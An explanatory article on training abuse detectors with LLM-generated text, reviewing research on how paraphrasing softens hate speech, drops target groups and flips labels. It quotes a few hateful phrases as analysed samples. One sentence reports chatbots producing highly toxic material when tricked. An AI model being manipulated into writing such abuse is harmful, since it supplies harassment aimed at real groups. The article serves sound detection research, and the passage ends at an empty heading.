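# Synthetic training data for abuse detectors and the abusive language it leaves out

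## How abuse detectors are trained and why developers use generated text

An abuse detector is a program that labels text as abusive or not. Social networks, game companies and newspapers with comment sections receive more messages than their staff could read, so they use detectors to remove messages or pass them to a human moderator. Toxicity, hate-speech, cyberbullying and extremism classifiers are all abuse detectors, and they differ mainly in what they count as abuse. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026), for example, defines hate speech as abusive language that targets specific groups, and toxic speech as vulgar or profane text, whether or not it attacks anybody.

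Developers train abuse detectors on examples. People used to write all of the examples, but now a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, often writes or rewords some of them. Researchers call such text synthetic data, and they call text that people wrote and labelled gold data. A detector needs examples of insults, slurs and threats, but AI companies put their models through safety training, which makes the models avoid such language. Sanitization is the loss of realistic abusive content when a model generates or rewrites text. Experiments on sanitization often show either that it happens or that it makes a detector worse, but not both.

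### From posts to a detector

Training an abuse detector starts with collecting posts. Most of what people write online is harmless, so a team that labelled a random sample would spend nearly all its money on harmless messages. Most teams search for suspicious words instead. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, began with a list of terms that internet users had reported as hateful. They found 33,458 Twitter users whose tweets contained those terms, downloaded the users' 85.4 million tweets, and drew about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three paid online workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the majority decided. Even in this preselected sample, only 5% of the tweets were labelled hate speech.

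Later experiments often use the resulting dataset, usually called the Davidson dataset, and two others. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of the same name, built from 20,148 posts on Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab. Annotators labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and marked which group it targets and which words led to their decision. Measuring Hate Speech is larger, with 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), annotators answered ten questions about each comment, on topics from sentiment and respect to violence and genocide. The answers combine into a continuous score. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* gives the size of the public release as 39,565 comments.

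Gold data also has faults, which matter when comparing it with synthetic data. People disagree about what is hateful. In HateXplain, agreement between annotators was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and for 919 posts all three annotators chose a different label. Searching by keyword also narrows the vocabulary. Mathew and colleagues found that three words, all slurs or derogatory names for a group, appear in 30% of their hateful posts. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) measured the problem by counting hateful posts without any known hate word, as a percentage of hateful posts with one. The figure is necessarily zero for a dataset that consists only of keyword matches, and it was 10.4% for one widely used dataset that mixed keyword search with random sampling. A synthetic dataset that repeats a few slurs may therefore be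 no narrower than the human one it replaces, so the two need to be compared.

Developers then train the detector, usually starting from an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Its makers have already trained it to fill in missing words across a large body of ordinary writing, so it already captures much of the language's statistical structure. Developers add one layer that converts the numbers into a score for each label. To fine-tune the model, they run the labelled posts through it in small batches and, after each batch, adjust its weights slightly so that the correct labels score higher. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) uses typical settings: 32 posts to a batch and at most five passes through the data, with an early stop if results on held-out posts stop improving.

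Through this procedure, the model learns to detect whatever separates the posts labelled abusive from the rest, without being given a definition of hate speech. If a particular slur is enough to tell them apart, the model relies on that slur.

### Precision, recall and the blind spot

Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are abusive, and 20 of those 100 use a slur that is not in the training data. Detector A flags 90 posts, of which 78 are abusive and 12 are harmless.

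Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, here 78/90, or 0.87. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the detector catches, 78/100, or 0.78. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector can't get a high F1 by flagging everything. Doing so here would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. F1 is calculated the same way for the harmless class. Detector A labels 910 posts as harmless, including 888 of the 900 that are harmless, so its F1 for that class is 0.98. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which is 0.90 for detector A.

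The detector missed all 20 posts with the new slur, though its overall results look good. The 78 abusive posts it caught were all among the 80 with familiar wording. A second detector, B, makes the same number of mistakes, but they are spread differently.

| | Caught, familiar wording (of 80) | Caught, new slur (of 20) | False alarms (of 900) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
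| Detector A | 78 | 0 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Detector B | 62 | 16 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

None of the four scores shows the difference between the two detectors. Detector A has a blind spot, a kind of abusive text that it systematically misses, and it gives no protection to people targeted with that slur.

In practice, the scores can overstate A's performance even more. Researchers commonly set aside part of a dataset for testing and train on the rest, so if the slur is missing from the training posts, it is probably missing from the test posts too. Without the 20 slur posts in the example, A's recall rises to 0.975 and its macro-F1 to 0.95, even though the detector is the same. An in-distribution test uses data from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source. The difference between the training data and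 the data a detector later processes is called distribution shift. It can come from a new platform, new slang, a different set of victims, or another team's idea of what counts as hate.

Girón and colleagues review a series of studies in which detectors that scored well on data similar to their training data did much worse on other datasets and put too much weight on a few hate-associated words. *HateDay* (2024) tested public detectors on 240,000 tweets drawn at random from everything posted on 21 September 2022. The detectors performed far worse than results on standard academic datasets had suggested, especially for non-European languages. One cause was that the hate in the academic datasets targeted different groups from those attacked most often that day.

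Detectors trained without any generated text also have blind spots. The best model that Davidson and colleagues trained, a simple one based mainly on word counts, had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on the hate class was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. The overall score was high because most of the tweets were offensive rather than hateful, and the model classified those well. It was good at detecting anti-black racism and homophobia, which were common in the data, but it missed a tweet with a rarer slur that demanded the deportation of Chinese people from Los Angeles. Researchers who find a blind spot in a detector trained on synthetic data therefore need to compare it with a detector trained on gold data before they attribute the blind spot to the generator.

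Some researchers have responded with tests that each target one weakness. *HateCheck* (2020) is a collection of short constructed sentences, each testing a single ability, such as handling negation or recognizing when someone quotes hate speech to condemn it. In *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), Jin, Wanner and Shvets argue that an average score on held-out data is inadequate, but they also find HateCheck's sentences too generic and simple to resemble real posts.

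### Why developers turn to generated text

Developers most often use generated text because they have too few abusive examples. The released version of the Davidson dataset has 24,783 tweets and, by the count in *HateCheck*, only 1,430 of them are hateful. If those are divided among a dozen target groups, some groups have almost no examples. *PersonaHate* (November 2026) still describes many hate-speech datasets as small, tied to one platform and badly imbalanced between identity groups. The shortage is worse outside English. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) describes data work as expensive and tedious where geography and language are barriers. Cost is an obstacle for large English projects too, and *ToxiLab* (2024) puts the cost of collecting enough harmful text in the millions.

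Casula (2024), in *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection*, lists several more reasons for using generated text: psychological harm to annotators, privacy, datasets that go out of date, and groups that the data under-represents. Datasets go out of date partly because slang changes and partly because platforms delete abusive posts and users delete their own. A team that has only a list of post identifiers may be unable to retrieve the texts a few years later. Generated text avoids this problem because its developers control where it is stored.

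Privacy is only a limited reason to use generated text. In *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, written at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024) see real promise in letting platforms share synthetic examples of bullying or self-harm with outside researchers. They also warn that a generator can reproduce fragments of the real posts it was built from. A large file of convincing hate speech can also be misused even if no real person appears in it, so its owners will restrict access anyway. Generated text only partly relieves annotators as well, since people still have to check what the model wrote.

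Platforms rarely have a large language model judge every message, because it is slow and expensive, according to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). A BERT-type classifier processes a message in one go, while a large language model produces its answer one piece at a time. The survey also cites measurements on financial text where each judgment cost orders of magnitude more than with a small model. Platforms tend to keep the large model for doubtful cases. A developer who uses it to write training data pays for that work once, in advance, and can then run a cheap detector on the traffic.

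Smaller fine-tuned models are often only slightly less accurate than much larger ones. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 73.8% accuracy on one dataset and 91.0% on another, compared with 75.7% and 91.9% for the twenty-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a comparison of 38 models, recorded 91.9% for RoBERTa on a balanced set of 267,000 posts. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, finds that BERT and RoBERTa are prominent in classification work and that online harassment gets less attention than slurs and stereotypes.

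Encoders may be losing their lead to larger language models. Edman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters, much bigger than BERT but small by current standards, on a combination of 36 English datasets. Across 17 tasks it averaged 70.3, compared with 68.5 for the best published system on each task and 55.3 for GPT5-mini, which they prompted without fine-tuning. The gain came from about 650,000 labelled examples, so switching to such models would not reduce the demand for training text.

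### Three ways of making it

In paraphrasing, the developer asks a language model to reword a real post, then adds the new version to the training set with the original post's label. The topics and opinions stay close to what people really wrote, but the copied label is right only if the rewording kept whatever made the post abusive.

A developer can also fine-tune, or further train, a language model on real abusive posts until its output resembles them, then use it to generate as many new posts as needed. Developers commonly train one generator only on hateful posts and another only on harmless ones, and label each new text according to the generator that produced it. Fine-tuning requires a fair number of real posts and access to the model's weights or a company's fine-tuning service, but it can partly override the model's tendency to produce polite text.

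Prompting from scratch needs no source post. The developer describes the text they want, perhaps naming a target group, a platform and a tone, and sometimes adds a few examples. The request determines the label, so text requested as hateful is labelled hateful. The method scales easily. Kath and colleagues describe a well-known dataset of 274,000 toxic and benign statements that researchers generated with GPT-3 and balanced across demographic groups. Safety training can interfere most with this method, because the model has no real post to stay close to and has not been retrained to weaken the effects of that training.

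With all three methods, the recorded label can be wrong. The standard remedy is classifier filtering, in which the developer trains an ordinary detector on gold data, runs it over the synthetic texts, and discards any text that the detector labels differently than intended. Some developers also require a minimum confidence. If a model has turned a hateful post into a polite complaint, the detector should label the new text as not hateful, and the developer would then discard it.

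The filter has blind spots too. Suppose detector A from the worked example serves as the filter, and the generator produces a realistic abusive post with the slur that was absent from A's training data. A scores the post as harmless, which conflicts with the intended label of "abusive", so the filter discards the kind of example that was worth adding. A strict filter gives cleaner labels but makes the dataset more like the gold data the developer already had. How much novelty is lost varies from case to case, and researchers can find out only by examining the discarded texts as well as the retained ones.

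Synthetic data also has to outperform oversampling, a very simple method in which developers copy the existing abusive posts several times so that they weigh more in training. Oversampling adds no new language, yet *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports that Casula and Tonelli, in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, found cases where it was competitive with generated text. If a detector improves after its developers add synthetic abuse, the improvement may therefore come entirely from a better balance between the classes.

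### Four losses

Abusive language can drop out of synthetic data in four ways, and each should leave a different mark on the detector.

Refusal is the easiest problem to see, because the developer asks for a threatening message and gets an apology. A researcher can count refusals, but the missing texts are not a random sample. A model is more likely to refuse to write a death threat than a sneer, so the detector would have too few examples of the worst abuse. Models differ a good deal in how readily they refuse. Kath and colleagues describe a 2024 study of ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Pi in which some refused to write cyberbullying text and others produced highly toxic material when prompted or tricked. A careless developer can make the training data worse by leaving the apologies in it, labelled "abusive".

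Softening is harder to spot because the model still returns a text, but one milder than the request or the original post. Kath and colleagues cite research in which language models, asked to explain why a post was toxic, often left out the toxic expressions. If the softening goes far enough, the text is no longer abusive but keeps its abusive label, which is called a label flip. A detector trained on many flipped texts is likely to flag polite disagreement, which would lower its precision. Some softened text that is still abusive might help in training, because detectors that rely on keywords tend to miss mildly worded hostility.

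A model may also write real abuse but keep using the same few insults. Training on this text produces detector A, which has high recall on familiar words and none on the rest. Safety training is one possible cause. Another is that generators favour probable text, and Johansson and colleagues warn that this alone can leave rare cases in an original dataset out of its synthetic counterpart. A model with no safety training could therefore show the same narrowing. Developers can check for it by counting how many different insults appear and how much of the data the most common ones cover, then comparing the results with the same counts for gold data. Gold data can be repetitive too, since three words appear in 30% of HateXplain's hateful posts.

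Finally, the text may stay hostile but lose its target, so that an attack on Muslims or gay people becomes an attack on "those people" or on nobody in particular. This removes the defining feature of hate speech. Girón and colleagues compared the definitions used by ten organisations and platforms, from the United Nations to TikTok, and all of them require an attack on a protected group. Without named groups in the training data, a detector has little basis for distinguishing hate speech from ordinary rudeness. However, Mathew and colleagues note that detectors often flag harmless comments that mention black, gay or Muslim people because those words appear mostly in hateful posts in the training data. Naming the groups less often in hateful training posts could reduce these false alarms, even as it makes hate speech harder to distinguish from rudeness.

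## What paraphrasing removed from real hateful posts

Many hateful comments became harmless when language models paraphrased them, and many no longer mentioned the group they had attacked. Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) report this in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, for which three models reworded a large hate-speech dataset and two annotators examined 3,500 texts by hand. The study tested the expectation that paraphrasing preserves more abusive language than prompting from scratch, because the model has a real post to work from. The models were Meta's Llama-2 Chat 7B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B Instruct and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. All three date from 2023, so the results describe an older generation of models.

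### How the researchers made and checked the texts

Casula and colleagues took 30,132 comments, 26% of them hateful, from Measuring Hate Speech, the dataset in which annotators answered ten questions about each comment. They gave each comment to each of the three models with the instruction "Paraphrase this text", and did not ask the models to keep its tone or make it milder. In a thesis that describes the experiment in more detail, Casula reports that the team ran the models in a compressed form and kept one paraphrase per comment. A program then removed badly formatted outputs and near-copies, such as a paraphrase that only added a comma and a capital letter. It filtered out 6% of Llama's texts and under 3% of each other model's.

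The annotators, a man and a woman, both knew online language, hate speech and machine-written text well. In one task they read 500 texts, a quarter of them real comments, and judged whether a person or a model had written each. In the other they read 3,000 paraphrases, 1,000 from each model, half of them based on comments labelled hateful and half on comments labelled harmless. They noted whether the model had followed the instruction, whether the text was hateful, and whether it mentioned anyone's age, disability, gender, origin, race, religion or sexuality. They used the dataset's guidelines so that their labels could be compared with the original ones.

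### Refusals and polite rewordings

Llama failed to produce a paraphrase in 14% of the texts the annotators read, Mistral in 11% and Mixtral in 5%. These failures include refusals and cases where the model described the comment instead of rewording it, so the refusal rates among these texts were no higher than these figures. The format check may already have removed some refusals before the annotators saw them. The annotators found few other basic mistakes, with faulty grammar in 1% to 2% of the texts and errors about the world in 4% to 5%.

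Most of the texts were therefore fluent paraphrases, but they didn't read like social media posts. The annotators recognized machine-written texts with 88% accuracy. Answering "model" every time would have scored 75%, because models wrote three-quarters of the sample, though the annotators didn't know that proportion. Less experienced readers might well have done worse.

Paraphrases were often recognizable by their convoluted phrasing and oddly courteous words. One commenter had demanded an end to "this queer feminist bullshit". The paraphrase opened with "kindly halt this conduct" and then objected to a blend of unconventional gender identities and feminist ideologies. It kept the topic and the disapproval but dropped the swear word and the open contempt. Such sentences contain very little of the wording that a detector trained on them would later have to recognize.

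### Hateful comments with harmless paraphrases

For all three models, almost half of the 1,000 paraphrases received a different label from the original comment, and most of these changes were from hateful to harmless. Because only half of the original comments were hateful, the share of hateful comments that became harmless must be higher than the share of all comments that changed label.

If, hypothetically, 450 of a model's 1,000 paraphrases changed label and 400 of those came from the 500 hateful comments, 80% of the hateful comments would have changed label, compared with 10% of the harmless ones. With 450 changes in total, "most" could mean anything from just over 45% of the hateful comments to nearly 90%. Casula and colleagues published the original label and the new judgement for each of the 3,000 texts, so other researchers can count exactly how many changed in each direction.

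The full dataset would have a smaller share of wrong labels than the sample because only 26% of its comments are hateful. At the illustrative rates above, 28% of all its labels would be wrong. But the detector learns what hate looks like from the texts labelled hateful, and 80% of the hateful labels would be wrong.

Classifier filtering also suggested that paraphrasing lost a great deal. The researchers filtered with a detector trained on the original comments, and the table shows what remained. The last row is an estimate based on the rounded percentages above it.

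| | Llama-2 Chat 7B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to paraphrase | 14% | 11% | 5% |
| Machine-written texts that annotators recognized | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Paraphrases before classifier filtering | 28,289 | 29,344 | 29,351 |
| Share labelled hateful before filtering | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Paraphrases after classifier filtering | 20,187 | 22,483 | 22,370 |
| Share labelled hateful after filtering | 2% | 4% | 3% |
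| Hateful-labelled paraphrases that passed | about 5% | about 12% | about 9% |

The filter kept nearly all the paraphrases of harmless comments and rejected about nine in ten paraphrases of hateful ones. That rejection rate probably overstates how much hate the models removed. The detector had learned from comments full of slurs, so it may have rejected paraphrases that were still hateful but used other words. Casula suspects it misjudged texts that differed too much from the original data. A developer who applied the filter would have had cleaner labels but only a few hundred hateful examples.

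The human figures also have a weakness, which leaves the size of the effect less certain than its direction. The two annotators labelled the paraphrases but not the original comments, whose labels came from the many people who had annotated the dataset. Some of the changes may therefore reflect a difference of opinion about a comment whose meaning had survived. The two annotators could also mark a text as unclear, an option the original labels lacked. They agreed with each other only moderately well on what was hateful, with a score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Casula accepts that disagreement and annotation errors explain some of the changes.

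Some harmless comments also became hateful. Many were sarcastic, and the model reworded them as if they were sincere. One writer mocked the idea that brown people are "barbaric" for defending their home, using quotation marks to show that this was someone else's view. The paraphrase dropped the quotation marks and presented the insult as the writer's own opinion. It kept the original label, so a detector trained on it would learn that a racist statement is harmless. Such errors could make a detector miss hate speech, whereas polite texts labeled hateful are more likely to cause false alarms.

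### Lost target groups

Over a third of the paraphrases no longer referred to the identity group in the original comment. Casula gives this figure mainly for Mixtral and found the same pattern in the other two models. The figure includes harmless comments as well as hateful ones. Mentions of gender, race and sexuality fell heavily, while mentions of religion and disability fell less.

The loss was even greater in comments that named several kinds of identity. After paraphrasing, more than half of them named only one kind or none. A comment about black women, for example, might become one about women, or about nobody in particular. Paraphrasing can therefore undo any balance between groups that a dataset's creators established, even if the recorded labels stay the same. A detector could then become worse at protecting the groups that had disappeared.

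Casula's explanation is that safety training concentrates on the groups that people attack most often. A model would then avoid insulting women or black people more reliably than it avoids insulting a less common target. The vocabulary of the original comments may also be a reason. In the hateful comments about race, gender and sexuality, the most characteristic words were mainly slurs and profanities. A slur often carries the insult and the target in one word, so a model that replaces it with "person" removes both. Hateful comments about religion more often used ordinary names such as "Jews" and "Muslims", which a model can keep while softening the rest. Disability does not fit this explanation well, because slurs were prominent there too, yet mentions of disability survived fairly often. Those slurs may have been easier to replace with phrases about intelligence or impairment.

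Models can also lose the target group when they write new text. Casula separately asked several older models to generate examples about a given identity group, then had people check the results. The most consistent model, Flan-T5, produced the right label in 94% of the checked texts after fine-tuning, but matched the requested group in only 66%. With a few examples instead of fine-tuning, it still got 89% of the labels right, but matched the group in only 36% of texts. Casula thinks the models struggled to satisfy several requirements at once. If so, some target groups may disappear because a model follows instructions poorly, even without any effect from safety training.

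### New words that signal hate

The researchers also looked for the words most typical of the hateful class, before and after paraphrasing. They used a normalized measure based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, hateful) = log [ P(word and hateful) / (P(word) × P(hateful)) ]

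If a quarter of all texts are hateful and a quarter of the texts containing "Tuesday" are hateful, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0, so the word doesn't help predict the label. If three-quarters of the texts containing a slur are hateful, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is positive.

In the original comments, slurs and swear words dominated the lists of the ten words most informative about the label for almost every identity category. After paraphrasing, none of the lists contained slurs. "Individuals", "person" and "people" replaced them, along with plain names for the groups. With Mixtral, "woman" became the most informative word for hateful texts about gender, and "homosexual" for those about sexuality. Some slurs may have survived paraphrasing, because a top-ten list leaves out rarer words.

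Paraphrasing can turn a neutral word into a sign of hate even if the model never uses the word in a hateful way. Suppose a dataset has 100 hateful and 300 harmless texts, and "woman" appears in 10 of the hateful ones and 30 of the harmless ones. Of the texts containing "woman", 25% are hateful, the same share as in the whole dataset, so the word doesn't help predict the label. A model then rewords 40 other hateful texts, replacing a misogynistic slur with "woman" in each, and the texts keep their original labels. "Woman" now appears in 50 texts labelled hateful and 30 labelled harmless, which raises the hateful share to 63%.

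Casula warns that a detector trained on the paraphrases could treat mentions of women or gay people as a sign of hate and flag harmless comments. Detectors trained on human text already make this mistake, as Mathew and colleagues noted, and paraphrasing could make it worse. The word lists alone don't show how often this would happen. On tests from unfamiliar sources, detectors trained on the unfiltered paraphrases scored higher than one trained on the original comments.

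Llama's most informative words for several identity categories include "language", "offensive", "derogatory", "respectful" and "respect". These words seldom appear in people's insults but often appear in model refusals and lectures to users. Llama also had the highest failure rate, so its refusals and comments about the posts probably ended up in the hateful class. A detector trained on that class could learn to associate calls for respectful language with hate speech.

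### A later test with GPT-4o-mini

In the closest test with a newer model, *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of softening by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They collected 599 slurs and other sensitive expressions from dictionaries, found 23,347 sentences containing them in a large collection of English web pages, and asked the model to paraphrase each sentence three times. As in the earlier study, the prompt gave no guidance on style.

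GPT-4o-mini directly refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests to paraphrase, or 0.3%. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases as formal or polite, informal, derogatory, or taboo, without knowing which were paraphrases. Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% became informal or polite. Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences stayed taboo, and about half became informal. Of the polite sentences, 87.1% stayed polite.

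The same group of annotators rated the originals and the paraphrases, so differences between annotators are less likely to explain these results. Random disagreement should also move sentences up the scale about as often as down. Ferrara and colleagues ran a statistical test of symmetry and found that the imbalance was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

The experiment is only a partial replication. Not every derogatory sentence is hate speech, and the collection included some that used a slur without attacking anyone, such as a question about HIV risk. Ferrara and colleagues did not record whether the paraphrases still identified the target group. They trained simple classifiers on the rated sentences but mixed originals and paraphrases, so the results do not show how training on paraphrases alone would affect a detector. Both studies used only English text. The newer experiment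 adds evidence that a model can soften abusive language on a large scale while almost never refusing, so a developer who only counted refusals would have noticed almost no problem.

### Whether safety training is the cause

Both teams attribute the softening to safety training. If they are right, the three models in the 2024 study should differ, since Mistral and Mixtral had fewer safeguards than Llama-2 Chat. The failure rates fit this expectation, but the label changes hardly do, since almost half of each model's texts changed label. Llama's hateful paraphrases passed the classifier filter least often, but few from the other two models passed either.

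This doesn't rule out safety training as a cause. Models with fewer safeguards may still have learned to avoid slurs, and the developers had trained all three to follow instructions helpfully. But a model might also paraphrase by rewriting text in standard written English, and would then remove swearing for the same reason it corrects spelling.

An earlier experiment in Casula's thesis helps to separate these explanations. Llama-2 Chat reworded about 3,000 comments from the same dataset, using one set of prompts that asked for a plain paraphrase and another that asked for more informal language. If the model had removed profanity only because it was writing formally, the informal prompts should have restored much of it. They restored a casual tone, with "dude", "hey", "yo" and "gonna" becoming typical of the abusive class, but little of the profanity. Nine of the ten most typical words in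 the original abusive comments were slurs, swear words or sexual terms, compared with one of the ten in the informal paraphrases. Llama evidently avoided profanity even when it wrote casually, which is what safety training would produce.

One slur still appeared among the top ten words under each set of prompts. Casula suggests that safety training had covered the most common insults and targets but left gaps elsewhere. The selection procedure offers a simpler explanation. Llama wrote at least nine versions of each comment, and the researchers used only versions whose label a detector had confirmed. If one version kept the slur, the detector was more likely to accept it. The filter may therefore explain the surviving slurs better than Llama's training does.

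Later work shows that a model's instructions and further training also affect how it handles abusive text. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that Llama-3 70B, when explicitly asked, consistently and accurately turned openly harmful posts into implicit, or indirectly worded, hate speech. The smaller 8B version often just repeated the prompt. A model with safety training can therefore keep the hostility when asked to, at least in a less explicit form. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that Llama 3 sometimes refused to translate toxic text, and that a version fine-tuned for translation refused less often. However, a model that stops refusing may still soften what it writes.

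A more direct test would give the same posts and prompt to one model before and after its safety training. None of these experiments did this, so safety training remains a plausible cause of the softening, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

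## Why detectors trained on softened posts scored higher on unfamiliar tests

Casula and colleagues found that detectors trained on paraphrased comments did much better on two tests from other sources than a detector trained on the original comments, even though paraphrasing had made many of the hateful comments harmless. They scored slightly lower on comments from the original dataset. Losing abusive language from the training data therefore doesn't always lower a detector's score. Part of the reason seems to be that the paraphrases made the detectors more likely to flag mildly worded text, which raises scores on both unfamiliar tests.

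### One familiar test and two unfamiliar ones

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa Large, an encoder with 355 million parameters, on the 30,132 original comments from Measuring Hate Speech, and separately on each model's paraphrases of them. They repeated every training run five times with different random settings and averaged the scores. They used 3,524 other comments from the same dataset for the in-distribution test.

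One out-of-distribution test was Multi-Domain Agreement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this dataset to study how much annotators disagree. It has 10,753 English tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Five people judged whether each tweet was offensive, and 31% of the tweets were offensive by majority vote. The researchers deliberately included many doubtful cases, and the annotators split three to two on 28% of the tweets. A tweet that calls a stranger a fool can count as offensive here without being hate speech, so a perfect hate-speech detector would miss many of the offensive tweets.

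The other test was HateCheck, the collection of short constructed sentences. It has 18 tests of different kinds of hate and 11 of harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a denial that a group deserves to die. Its creators chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They wrote most of the sentences as templates and filled in the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. Of the 3,728 sentences, 2,563 (69%) are hateful.

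The table gives macro-F1 for RoBERTa Large. Each range covers the paraphrases from Llama, Mistral and Mixtral.

| Training data | Measuring Hate Speech | Multi-Domain Agreement | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Paraphrases, unfiltered | 0.754–0.772 | 0.675–0.687 | 0.603–0.665 |
| Paraphrases, filtered | 0.802–0.808 | 0.525–0.539 | 0.346–0.371 |
| Originals and unfiltered paraphrases | 0.809–0.812 | 0.583–0.593 | 0.558–0.619 |
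| Originals and filtered paraphrases | 0.813–0.816 | 0.527–0.531 | 0.451–0.464 |

Training on unfiltered paraphrases lowered scores by 4 to 6 points on familiar comments, but raised them by 17 to 18 points on Multi-Domain Agreement and 22 to 28 on HateCheck. Scores varied far less by chance between training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.027.

Combining the paraphrases with the original comments preserved the score on familiar comments and kept nearly half of the gain on Multi-Domain Agreement and about four-fifths of the gain on HateCheck. A developer who has the original data would probably prefer this option. However, the combined set was almost twice as large, so the detector also trained for almost twice as many steps. The researchers did not train a detector on the original comments for equally long.

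Two smaller encoders showed the same pattern. On HateCheck, RoBERTa Base rose from 0.314 to between 0.490 and 0.551, and DeBERTa Base rose from 0.347 to between 0.597 and 0.638. They lost more on familiar comments, dropping 6 to 10 points.

The detector trained on original comments was a weak baseline. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of earlier work, describes a comparison of four datasets in which BERT lost 2 to 30 points of macro-F1 when tested on data from another source. RoBERTa Large lost 30 points on Multi-Domain Agreement and 43 on HateCheck.

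### What happened after filtering

Classifier filtering removed most of the improvement on unfamiliar tests. It reduced the number of Llama's paraphrases labelled hateful from roughly 7,400 to 400. The gain on Multi-Domain Agreement shrank from 17 points to 3, and the HateCheck score fell below that of the detector trained on original comments. The two smaller encoders kept between a quarter and a half of the gain on Multi-Domain Agreement, but little or none of the gain on HateCheck.

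The filter was a detector trained on the original comments, so a new detector trained on the paraphrases it accepted would tend to reproduce its classifications, including the mistaken ones. This may be why 400 hateful examples among 20,000 texts were enough for a score of 0.805 on familiar comments, almost equal to the original 0.811. It would also explain the poor results on unfamiliar tests.

The filter removed mild texts and many mislabelled ones, and these were the texts that had helped on unfamiliar tests. But it also cut the hateful share of the training set from 26% to 2%, so part of the lost gain may come from the shortage of hateful examples rather than from the removal of mild ones. Discarding hateful paraphrases at random until they made up only 2% of the set would separate the two effects, but Casula and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

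### Choosing one rewrite out of nine

A related experiment kept far more of the data after filtering. In *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024) wanted to replace datasets that researchers can't share for privacy reasons. They used Llama-2 Chat to rewrite 3,013 comments from Measuring Hate Speech and 2,161 tweets from Multi-Domain Agreement, with the plain and informal prompts described earlier. They generated at least nine versions of each post for each type of prompt, then picked one at random from those that passed the filter.

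This procedure kept a rewrite for 81% to 86% of the comments and 67% to 72% of the tweets. Repeated attempts make a large difference. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, which is about the rate for Llama's hateful paraphrases in the larger study, the chance that at least one of nine would pass is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37

Attempts at the same post aren't really independent, so this is only an illustration. But even if every comment that dropped out was hateful, at least a quarter of the hateful comments had a usable rewrite.

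The researchers trained RoBERTa Large on each version and tested it on both datasets and on HateCheck. The scores are again macro-F1.

| Source of the training data | Version | Multi-Domain Agreement | Measuring Hate Speech | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Domain Agreement | Original | 0.779 | 0.661 | 0.519 |
| | Paraphrased | 0.779 | 0.680 | 0.508 |
| | Informal | 0.783 | 0.684 | 0.470 |
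| Measuring Hate Speech | Original | 0.540 | 0.791 | 0.338 |
| | Paraphrased | 0.629 | 0.787 | 0.351 |
| | Informal | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.359 |

The rewrites selected because a detector already recognised them worked as well as the originals on familiar data, even though there were fewer of them. The only large improvement on unfamiliar data was for detectors trained on Measuring Hate Speech and tested on Multi-Domain Agreement, whose scores rose by 7 to 9 points. On HateCheck, the changes ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 5.

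The rewrites made the original tweets harder to trace. An annotator took 100 rewritten tweets for each type of prompt and tried to find the originals with a search engine. Searching for the original wording turned up 60% to 62% of the tweets that were still online, while searching for the rewritten wording turned up none. Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli caution that a rewrite can still contain personal information from the post, and that the model could add some from its own training data. Checking what each rewrite reveals about its author would be stronger evidence of anonymity than a failed search.

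### More varied wording

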